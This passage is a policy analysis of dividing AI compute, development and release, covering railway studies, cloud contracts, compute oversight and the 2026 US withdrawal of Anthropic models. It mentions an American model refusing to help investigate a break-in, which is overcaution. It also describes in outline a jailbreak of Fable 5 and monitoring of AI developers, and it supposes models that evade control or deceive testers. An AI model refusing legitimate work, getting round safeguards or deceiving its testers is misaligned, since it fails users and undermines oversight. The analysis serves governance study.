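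Mizutani, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing the Costs of Vertical Separation, Integration, and Intermediate Organisational Structures*, estimated how total costs differed between these structures, using data on 33 European and East Asian railways from 1994 to 2010 and allowing for each railway's size, traffic, wages and other prices. Full separation made no difference to costs at average traffic, but raised them on busier railways and lowered them on quieter ones. For a railway with an average share of freight, their estimates imply that separation adds about 30% to costs at twice the average traffic and saves about 23% at half the average.

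The likely reason is coordination. The track company can easily close a section of a quiet line for repairs, but on a crowded line every repair disrupts somebody's trains, and each company looks after its own costs instead of the whole system's. Freight also made separation more expensive, perhaps because freight trains do not keep to a fixed timetable. The holding-company model cost about 5% less than full integration, although that difference was only weakly significant.

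Mizutani and colleagues estimated that forcing every EU railway to separate fully would cost an extra €5.8 billion a year, or €14.5 billion if traffic grew by half. The Community of European Railways, an industry association, helped pay for the research, and its members checked and corrected some of the data. Many members were national railways that stood to lose from a forced split. This makes a later check valuable, though it doesn't prove bias.

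Two of the same researchers have extended the data to 2017. *The cost effects of investment coordination under alternative vertical structures* (Smith, Sun and Mizutani, 2026) again finds that separation suits quieter railways, but the break-even point has risen from about average traffic to 1.33 times the average, or about 85 trains a day on each stretch of line. Separation looked better with more years of experience, as it did in electricity.

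Smith and colleagues also found that in separated railways, 10% more investment in infrastructure went with about 1% lower total costs, while integrated railways showed no such effect. They had expected separated railways to handle large investments badly, because the track company and the train companies would have to plan them together. With very low investment, separation lowered costs only up to 0.61 times the average traffic, but with very high investment it did so up to 2.1 times. New signals may prevent the disruptions that separated companies find hardest to manage, or outside regulators may examine a separate track company's spending more closely, but the data don't show which explanation is right. Neither railway study could randomly assign structures to countries, and countries that chose separation may differ from those that didn't in ways the models don't account for.

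### The broken rail at Hatfield

Separation can do harm when the boundary between companies is badly managed, as it was on Britain's railway. In the mid-1990s the government split up the national operator, British Rail. A new company, Railtrack, took over the track and signals, and other companies ran the trains. Railtrack paid contractors to inspect and maintain the track, and often paid different contractors to replace worn rails.

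On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail shattered under a London to Leeds express travelling at about 115 miles an hour near Hatfield, north of London. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had known for months that the rail was in poor condition. Replacement rails lay beside the track for another contractor to install, but nobody had ordered trains to slow down in the meantime.

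Investigators blamed the contractor, Balfour Beatty, for poor inspection and maintenance, and Railtrack for failing to manage it. Railtrack had so little reliable information about the rest of its track that it imposed more than a thousand emergency speed restrictions, and services took many months to recover. The cost helped push the company into insolvency a year later. Its successor, Network Rail, brought maintenance in-house, but separate companies continued to run the trains.

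Network Rail's choice is a fair guide to what went wrong. The fatal weakness was the split between the owner of the track and the people who worked on it, because Railtrack had given up the knowledge it needed to judge its contractors' work. The wider split between track and trains probably added pressure, since Railtrack owed the train companies compensation for many delays, but Britain repaired the weakness without ending that split.

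The equivalent in AI would be a dangerous flaw in a released model. The developer has discovered it, but a second company must patch it on its servers, and a third company's customers are exploiting it in the meantime. Any law that divides these jobs should specify which organisation must restrict the service until the repair is finished, and give it the power to do so without waiting for the others.

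### Which AI boundaries resemble the successful ones?

Separation has worked best where little has to cross the boundary and what does cross it rarely changes. A power station delivers electricity at a standard frequency, and the buyer doesn't need to know how the station works. Running a finished model for customers is a bit like this, because the customer only sends a request and gets an answer. OpenAI's models already run on rival companies' clouds. More has to cross the boundary when the developer updates the model every few weeks or changes its safeguards after an attack. There is hardly any boundary between training and internal use, since researchers must run a model to train it. Separating those two would be hard, as it is to separate track from trains on a very crowded railway line.

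Although AI companies are investing enormous sums, the finding that heavy investment favours separation is too weak a basis for splitting them. The railways were mostly renewing and extending networks that engineers had understood for a century.

The service also has to be measurable, or the two sides can't write a contract that protects them both. A unit of electricity is the same whoever generates it, and a reactor is either running or not. Computing power is also fairly easy to measure, because a customer can count chip-hours, record outages and time the results. A model's safety is much harder to specify. Two models can earn the same scores on every agreed test and still respond differently to a dangerous request that nobody thought to include. A separate company paid to run safety tests could therefore meet its contract and miss the problem, just as Railtrack's contractors could collect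 their fees while a rail was cracking.

Finally, someone has to be able to oversee the companies on both sides of a separation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected reactors before and after the sales, under the same rules, so a change of owner did not create a gap in oversight. American frontier AI has no regulator with comparable experience or routine access. An official would learn little about what happens on a cloud company's machines from the safety frameworks that some states make developers publish.

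By these standards, computing is the easiest function to separate from model development, public release is harder, and internal use is the hardest. The studies leave out the benefit that safety advocates care about most. A cost study would record a refused release only as lost output, even if the refusal had prevented a catastrophe, so these figures cannot show whether an independent veto is worth its cost. They do suggest that separating computing need not be ruinously expensive.

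## AI developers that depend on other companies' computers

OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work on other companies' computers, so their contracts are already a partial trial of separating compute from research. If separate ownership restrains a developer, there should be some sign of it by now, such as a supplier that delayed a training run because it doubted the developer's precautions. Google is a rough comparison, because it trains and runs Gemini mainly on its own chips in its own data centres.

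The trial is only partial, because the largest suppliers also invest in the developers and compete with them.

### From one supplier to many

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and for years was its only cloud supplier. It had invested $13.75 billion by late 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which also examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

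Microsoft has since loosened its hold on OpenAI. In January 2025 it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity in exchange for the first chance to provide any new capacity. In October 2025 it gave that up too, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft then held about 27% of OpenAI. In 2026 it also gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models, as Malik (2026) reports in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*. The new terms allow Microsoft to compete with OpenAI directly, according to Sweezy (2026) in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

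Microsoft still needs OpenAI's money. It took in about $10 billion from their agreements in one quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, has found other suppliers and investors. Amazon, already a shareholder in Anthropic, completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a roughly 5% stake, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

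Anthropic rents computing capacity from four main suppliers. The table gives the amounts in Anthropic's amended prospectus, which Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the terms for leaving, which Zinner (2026) describes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
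| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only if Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side may give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another |

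Anthropic owes the first three companies a combined $276.2 billion even if it leaves their machines idle. Google and Amazon also finance it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more, released in stages as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones. The agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, but each can waive its own cap.

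These investors can't vote out Anthropic's managers, because the class of shares that its business partners mainly hold has no vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But a supplier can have influence without votes. FTC staff found that some cloud companies had consultation rights, board seats or preferential treatment. They also found "circular spending", in which a developer had to spend much of a supplier's investment on that supplier's cloud.

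The study describes terms as of September 2024 and does not assess whether anyone broke the law. Two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Later in 2025, the law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* that the study's significance was uncertain under the new administration.

Google does most of its work on its own computers, so no supplier could stop Gemini by withholding machines. But even Google rents some capacity from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). Comparing Google with OpenAI and Anthropic can't show whether renting makes a developer more careful, because Google differs from them in too many other ways.

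### What a supplier can see

A supplier can only act as a check if it knows something about what its customer is doing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose giving compute providers four roles:

- securing their sites, so that nobody steals the weights or disrupts models that critical services depend on;
- keeping records of which customers use how much compute;
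- verifying who the customers are and whether their work complies with the rules;
- enforcing those rules by restricting or cutting off customers who break them.

A cloud company could do much of this without reading its customers' files. It already has billing records and basic technical data on how its chips are working. Heim and colleagues argue that these are probably enough to tell what type of work a customer is doing and how much compute it has used. For example, a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while serving a model to the public means answering many separate requests, whose number rises and falls through the day.

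The amount of compute is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of full speed for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The supplier could therefore tell that this run was just over that threshold, even without knowing what the model was learning.

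The compute provider could not tell which data the developer used, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the developer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is working on it, will eventually let developers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

Training has become harder to distinguish from use, because much of reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use. A supplier would also struggle to tell whether a model was answering paying customers or doing research for the developer, so its records would be weakest on internal deployment. Anthropic spreads its work across several clouds, so each supplier sees only part of it, and a regulator would have to combine their records.

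Biden's order began to make record-keeping a legal duty by directing the government to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before those rules were final. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers and be able to shut down their work, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The state laws passed since then apply to developers, and the EU's AI Act puts its main duties on companies that make or deploy AI. No major law appears to have adopted all four roles.

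Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, so Google could not avoid them by calling its computing internal. But Google would then keep the records on itself and decide whether to cut off its own access. Separate ownership has an advantage here, because an outside supplier's records do not depend on the developer's honesty.

### How suppliers have used their power

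The closest thing to a safety condition on compute came from Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. In spring 2026 Anthropic was badly short of computers. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). In May, SpaceX leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

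Three months after calling Anthropic "evil", Musk wrote that he had spent time with its senior staff to learn how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and that he was impressed, as Willison records. He added that SpaceX could take its computers back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) writes in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that it is unclear whether the contract gives SpaceX that right.

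Musk looked into Anthropic's safety work before agreeing to the lease, but he applied his own unpublished standard and had commercial reasons to say yes. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) notes that SpaceX had already moved its own training to another site, and that Bloomberg reported technical problems in using Colossus 1 for Grok. Musk's company was also poorly placed to judge harm, since earlier that year Grok had generated at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women in nine days, as well as images of minors (Euronews, 2026).

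SpaceX's 90-day exit clause requires no reason, so SpaceX doesn't need a safety clause to leave its compute deal with Anthropic. Musk wrote that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's", according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). He also said that SpaceX might pull back if capacity became "super tight", according to *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* (Jain, 2026).

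The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that, if computing became scarce, SpaceX could also use the exit clause to end the agreement and offer the same machines back at two or three times the price. Musk replied that SpaceX faced a risk too, because it would earn less if computing became cheap, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

None of these reasons for leaving concerns safety, and 90 days is far too long to wait if a model is doing serious harm. The companies have since made a quick exit harder. The June terms allowed either side to give notice from about August 2026, but by October the companies had postponed that date to January 2027 and raised the full monthly payment from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion.

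There is no well-known case of a supplier delaying or refusing a frontier developer's work on safety grounds. Suppliers may have raised concerns privately, and outsiders would probably not hear about it.

In one well-known case, however, a supplier helped to defeat a developer's internal check. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed him, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. The board had complained that Altman was not candid with it, and did not cite a particular safety decision. Even so, Microsoft had sided with the chief executive against the directors who were supposed to supervise him.

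### Why a supplier would rather not refuse

When a company rents computers to an AI developer, invests in it and also competes with it, none of these interests depends on whether the developer's models are safe. The company earns more rent when the developer uses more computers, and its investment gains value when the developer grows. As a competitor, it benefits when the developer does badly, which gives it a reason to refuse compute, but that reason is just as strong when the developer's model is harmless.

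Companies that rent out compute can have a strong financial interest in keeping AI developers as customers. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its revenue from renting compute to those two companies. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. Refusing to serve that customer on safety grounds could cost SpaceX about a third of its revenue.

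If the Anthropic agreements ended, SpaceX might not lose that income for long. It told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the machines because frontier computing was scarce. In a shortage, a supplier can turn a developer away with little loss of income, but it also has the most to gain from raising the price or keeping the machines for its own model. In a glut, it needs every customer, and a developer it turns away can go elsewhere. A supplier's power to refuse therefore depends on the market for chips rather than on how dangerous the model is.

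Financing terms also push developers towards growth. If Anthropic held back a profitable model for safety reasons and missed a revenue target, Google could defer some of its funding. This risk is small for now, because Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its fixed bills are a larger source of pressure. Anthropic has commitments of $69.8 billion due within a year, and pausing a training run would not reduce the minimum it has to pay, although it could use the idle machines to serve customers.

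Competition also makes it harder for suppliers to see what their customers are doing. FTC staff found that cloud partners could obtain sensitive information about developers' models, methods, customers and finances, and might use it to build rival products. Developers therefore have good reason to withhold from their suppliers some of the information needed for a safety check.

Renting computers gives a company that does not report to the developer's chief executive records and the power to cut off the developer's service, but little reason to use that power. A law could supply the reason by requiring suppliers to act in defined circumstances and protecting them from lawsuits when they did. It could also forbid suppliers to own shares in developers or build rival models. That would remove their interests as investors and competitors, but they would still want the developers' rental payments.

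### A public supplier

A public or utility-style supplier, like the one Schneier and Sanders propose, would own no shares in developers and have no competing model. It might still want to sell as much computing power as possible, especially if regulators let its profits rise with the amount of equipment it owned. A utility also normally has to serve every customer on equal terms, so it is poorly suited to deciding which customers to refuse on safety grounds. The law would have to give that decision to someone else and require the utility to carry it out.

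A public supplier would also be expensive, since Anthropic's commitments alone are close to $900 billion. It could start with a smaller share of the market, but then developers could avoid its conditions by renting from private companies.

The greater danger is that a government that controlled the only large supplier could abuse it for political reasons. It could withhold computing power from a company whose owners criticised it, favour a friendly one, or demand changes in how a model answered questions. It might not need to issue a ban, because it could put the company last in line for new chips and blame a shortage.

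A private supplier's decisions can depend just as much on one person. Gene Munster, an investment manager, gave the SpaceX deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and told Roytburg that his main doubt was whether Musk would change his mind. If Musk did, Anthropic could still get at least part of the computing power it needed from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, whereas a developer with a single public supplier would have no alternative.

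Politicians also have some control over compute without owning any. Palihapitiya expected SpaceX's bargaining power to grow because newly elected governors might slow the building of data centres. One of those governors, Gina Hinojosa of Texas, had campaigned for a pause in approving new data centres. Such a pause would limit the supply of compute but also strengthen the companies that already own it.

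Several regional utilities, answering to different governments and competing with private suppliers, would be harder for one politician to control than a single utility. Legislators could also list the grounds on which a utility could refuse a developer, require it to publish its reasons and give developers a quick appeal to a court. But a developer refused by one supplier could take the same training run to another. To prevent that, a refusal would have to bind every supplier, and whoever could issue it would have the central control that the regional utilities were meant to prevent.

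## The US government's control over AI releases in 2026

In 2026 the US government gained much of that central control without supplying any developer's computers. It had two disputes with Anthropic over deployment authority. Early in the year they clashed over what the military could do with Claude, and in June the government forced the company to take two new models off the market.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

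Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

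Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates below from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work either. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

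The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on how it used Claude, and it worried about Anthropic's power over the model after the sale. Judge Gregory Katsas later wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the department considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Any customer has this problem if the developer keeps updating the model the customer depends on. Wang argues that a bank should have final authority over its own AI agents because it is accountable for the results, and this argument also partly supports the Pentagon's position.

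Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, even where the law might allow those uses. The comparison with a bank is weaker here because regulators and courts can examine what a bank does, while much military and intelligence work is secret. A supplier's refusal may therefore be one of the few outside checks on that work. If Congress had already moved deployment authority from Anthropic to a federal agency, the Pentagon would have been negotiating with another part of the government.

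Anthropic sued on 9 March, according to Rundle (2026) in *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban*. It had to go to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one of the supply chain risk designations was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The other designation rested on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk.

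On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude.

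### Two models withdrawn and a third delayed

The Pentagon's label still allowed Anthropic to sell to everyone else. The June dispute began with an executive order that was supposed to leave release decisions to developers.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. An unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the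 White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. By its own terms, this part of the signed order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a related model that Anthropic had released to the public that week. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

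The letter did not describe the security concern in detail. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers and investors, so a supplier's work contributed to this safety intervention, although the government carried it out.

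Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as a narrow **jailbreak**, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores some of its safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws, which the company said other public models could find without any jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models on this basis would stop nearly all new releases. The argument is self-interested but strong, since Commerce had not said how Fable 5 differed from the models it left alone.

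The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a confidential notice to tell one company that it now needed a licence to export a particular item. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries.

Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might train a copy of the model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this would be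 enough, because the rules already exclude finished software from this kind of export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work out the original code from it.

Legion Legaltech sued over the restriction on 23 June. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit, following private negotiations with Anthropic, and both models were fully available again on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no developer was supposed to need approval under the order of 2 June.

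On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" for customers who had expected an open launch. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Commerce Department had sent OpenAI no public order, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

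### A veto without custody, compute or published rules

The agencies reportedly finished their voluntary framework in early August, but the White House refused to publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner's (2026) Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system, as the Hyperdimensional essay had in June. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch.

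The government therefore held a veto over releases but very little else. Anthropic kept its weights and its rented computers. The June letter was about foreign nationals, so American employees could keep using both models inside the company, including for research on the next model. The most drastic federal intervention so far did not restrict most internal deployment, and neither would nearly all the proposals for dividing the industry.

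The veto also works only on some models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours. But if a developer has published the weights, a letter to the developer cannot remove the copies other people have. A Chinese developer also does not have to obey Commerce.

On 4 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner of Virginia, asked the administration to explain its oversight of AI releases. In their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they accept that the government may have had real security concerns. Their main complaint is that nobody can plan around secret rules. A hospital or an allied government that might lose an American model overnight has a reason to choose a Chinese one, and a developer has a reason to delay its launch. The senators ask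 which laws the administration relies on, how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company can appeal.

The senators have weaker evidence that customers are already moving to Chinese models. They note that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but that reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behaviour. They also describe a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because an American one refused to help. Developers' models were refusing such requests before June, so this example supports the complaint that safeguards are over-cautious at least as well as the complaint that the federal government is unpredictable.

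The government's influence over who gets early access may prove just as important. About 100 organisations had access through the process by August, but officials had published no criteria for choosing them, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. An approved bank can use a new model to find security flaws in its software weeks before an unapproved rival can. Small companies and university researchers are unlikely to have the connections to negotiate early access.

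### Whether the government can judge a model

The main civilian body for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It has no power to stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed before 2026 to give NIST access to their major new models before and after launch. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require NIST to publish its results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

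CAISI is much smaller than the companies it tests. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would support 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Anthropic's purchase commitments due within a year average about $8 million an hour, so $10 million would cover about 75 minutes. The June order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear what resources the agencies would have for the new benchmark or which of them would do the technical work.

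The order also gives CAISI a minor role. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, while Commerce is only consulted, through the director of NIST. De Mooy writes that days after the president signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Those assessments had given outsiders a way to check official judgements.

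The NSA has far more money and knows a great deal about hacking. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the government as a whole has intelligence, expertise in weapons and secure computing facilities that no company can match. This is probably true, but these advantages help only with dangers that officials have been told to look for. The benchmark in the June order measures cyber abilities, not whether a model could help make a biological weapon or evade its developer's control.

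Early access alone would not have prevented the trouble in June. Anthropic says that before launch it worked with the US government and other testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days after release, officials acted on a much narrower jailbreak. They seem to have lacked an agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak had to be to justify action, which they could have written with very little effort.

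### Who could say no under the proposed laws

Warner's Secure AI Act, which he unveiled in July, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, the developer would have to hand over the weights and everything needed to run the model. The NSA would then offer guidance, which the developer could ignore. A new risk board based at NIST would set the tests that decide which models are covered.

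In June the government had a veto but little evidence that it was willing to show. Warner's bill would get it much better evidence without adding a new veto. The bill doesn't provide a way to settle disagreements about test results or specify what happens if the NSA is still testing after 21 days. A company that refused access could be fined at least $100,000 a day. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX about a thousand times that amount each day for computers, so the minimum fine alone would not deter a developer of that size. Commerce could also send another letter after reading the NSA's results, unless Congress restricted the use of export controls as well.

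A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, relies instead on **independent verification organisations**, private bodies that check developers against public safety standards. In the usual version, the government sets the goals and licenses the verifiers, and the verifiers compete to design good tests. This could make up for CAISI's small staff because verifiers can pay specialists more than the civil service does. But a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier may look for a lenient one, so the licensing agency must be able to inspect the verifiers' work and revoke the licences of bad ones. A failed check keeps a model off the market only if the law requires a pass before release.

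Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic agreed to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

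In June, a judge would have asked the Commerce Department to explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on sale. But a standard of imminent catastrophe would also protect developers from justified intervention, because early evidence of a new danger is usually ambiguous, as it was when the emergency cooling water missed the core in the Idaho reactor tests. A model that deceived its testers in a few experiments might be very dangerous, but officials could not prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

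| Design | Who can say no | On what evidence | What appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice since June 2026 | The Commerce Department, or officials making informal requests | Unpublished | Private negotiation or a lawsuit | In use |
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | Nobody; the NSA tests and advises | Tests of dangerous abilities | No process for disputed results | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Independent verification organisations (Obernolte and Trahan) | A verifier, if the law makes passing a condition of release | The verifier's tests against public standards | Would depend on the licensing rules | Proposed |
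| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | A higher court | Published by Politico in October 2026; under revision |

According to King & Spalding, leading AI companies have also proposed a self-regulatory body and discussed it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The body would be modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The proposal resembles the jointly funded supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. But because there are only a few frontier developers, each member would have great influence over its own regulator.

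None of these designs settles how quickly officials must decide. De Mooy would set a maximum period for review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific law and gave written reasons. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Combining the two would let officials act within hours on incomplete evidence but make them defend the decision within weeks. The combined system would still have to allow restrictions without proof that catastrophe is certain, or the court would end every restriction as soon as it heard the case.

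Congress is unlikely to settle any of this soon. King & Spalding did not expect Warner's bill to pass in its current form before the session ended, and any bill still pending will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Until Congress acts, the secret framework and the export-control power remain in place.

### Replacing one concentration of power with another

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case against executive control. While the rules stay secret, it says, the administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Officials could also demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. These abuses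 are hypothetical, but the public might never learn of them under the June arrangement.

Some critics think the government has already abused its power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were less worried about Fable 5 than eager to hurt a company they disliked. The San Francisco ruling makes this plausible, since the judge concluded that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic. The evidence that the June order was also punishment is weaker. The administration held back GPT-5.6 too, although OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Pentagon, and it restored Anthropic's models within three weeks. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes the summer's restrictions as "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and blames hurried decisions. Either explanation is a reason to want published rules, because hurried decisions can do as much damage as vindictive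 ones.

Defenders of a government role reply that somebody will hold this power anyway. They argue that when Anthropic decides alone, a few unelected executives choose what hundreds of millions of people may use and profit from approving releases, whereas voters can replace a president. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model. Anthropic itself said on the day it lost Fable 5 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

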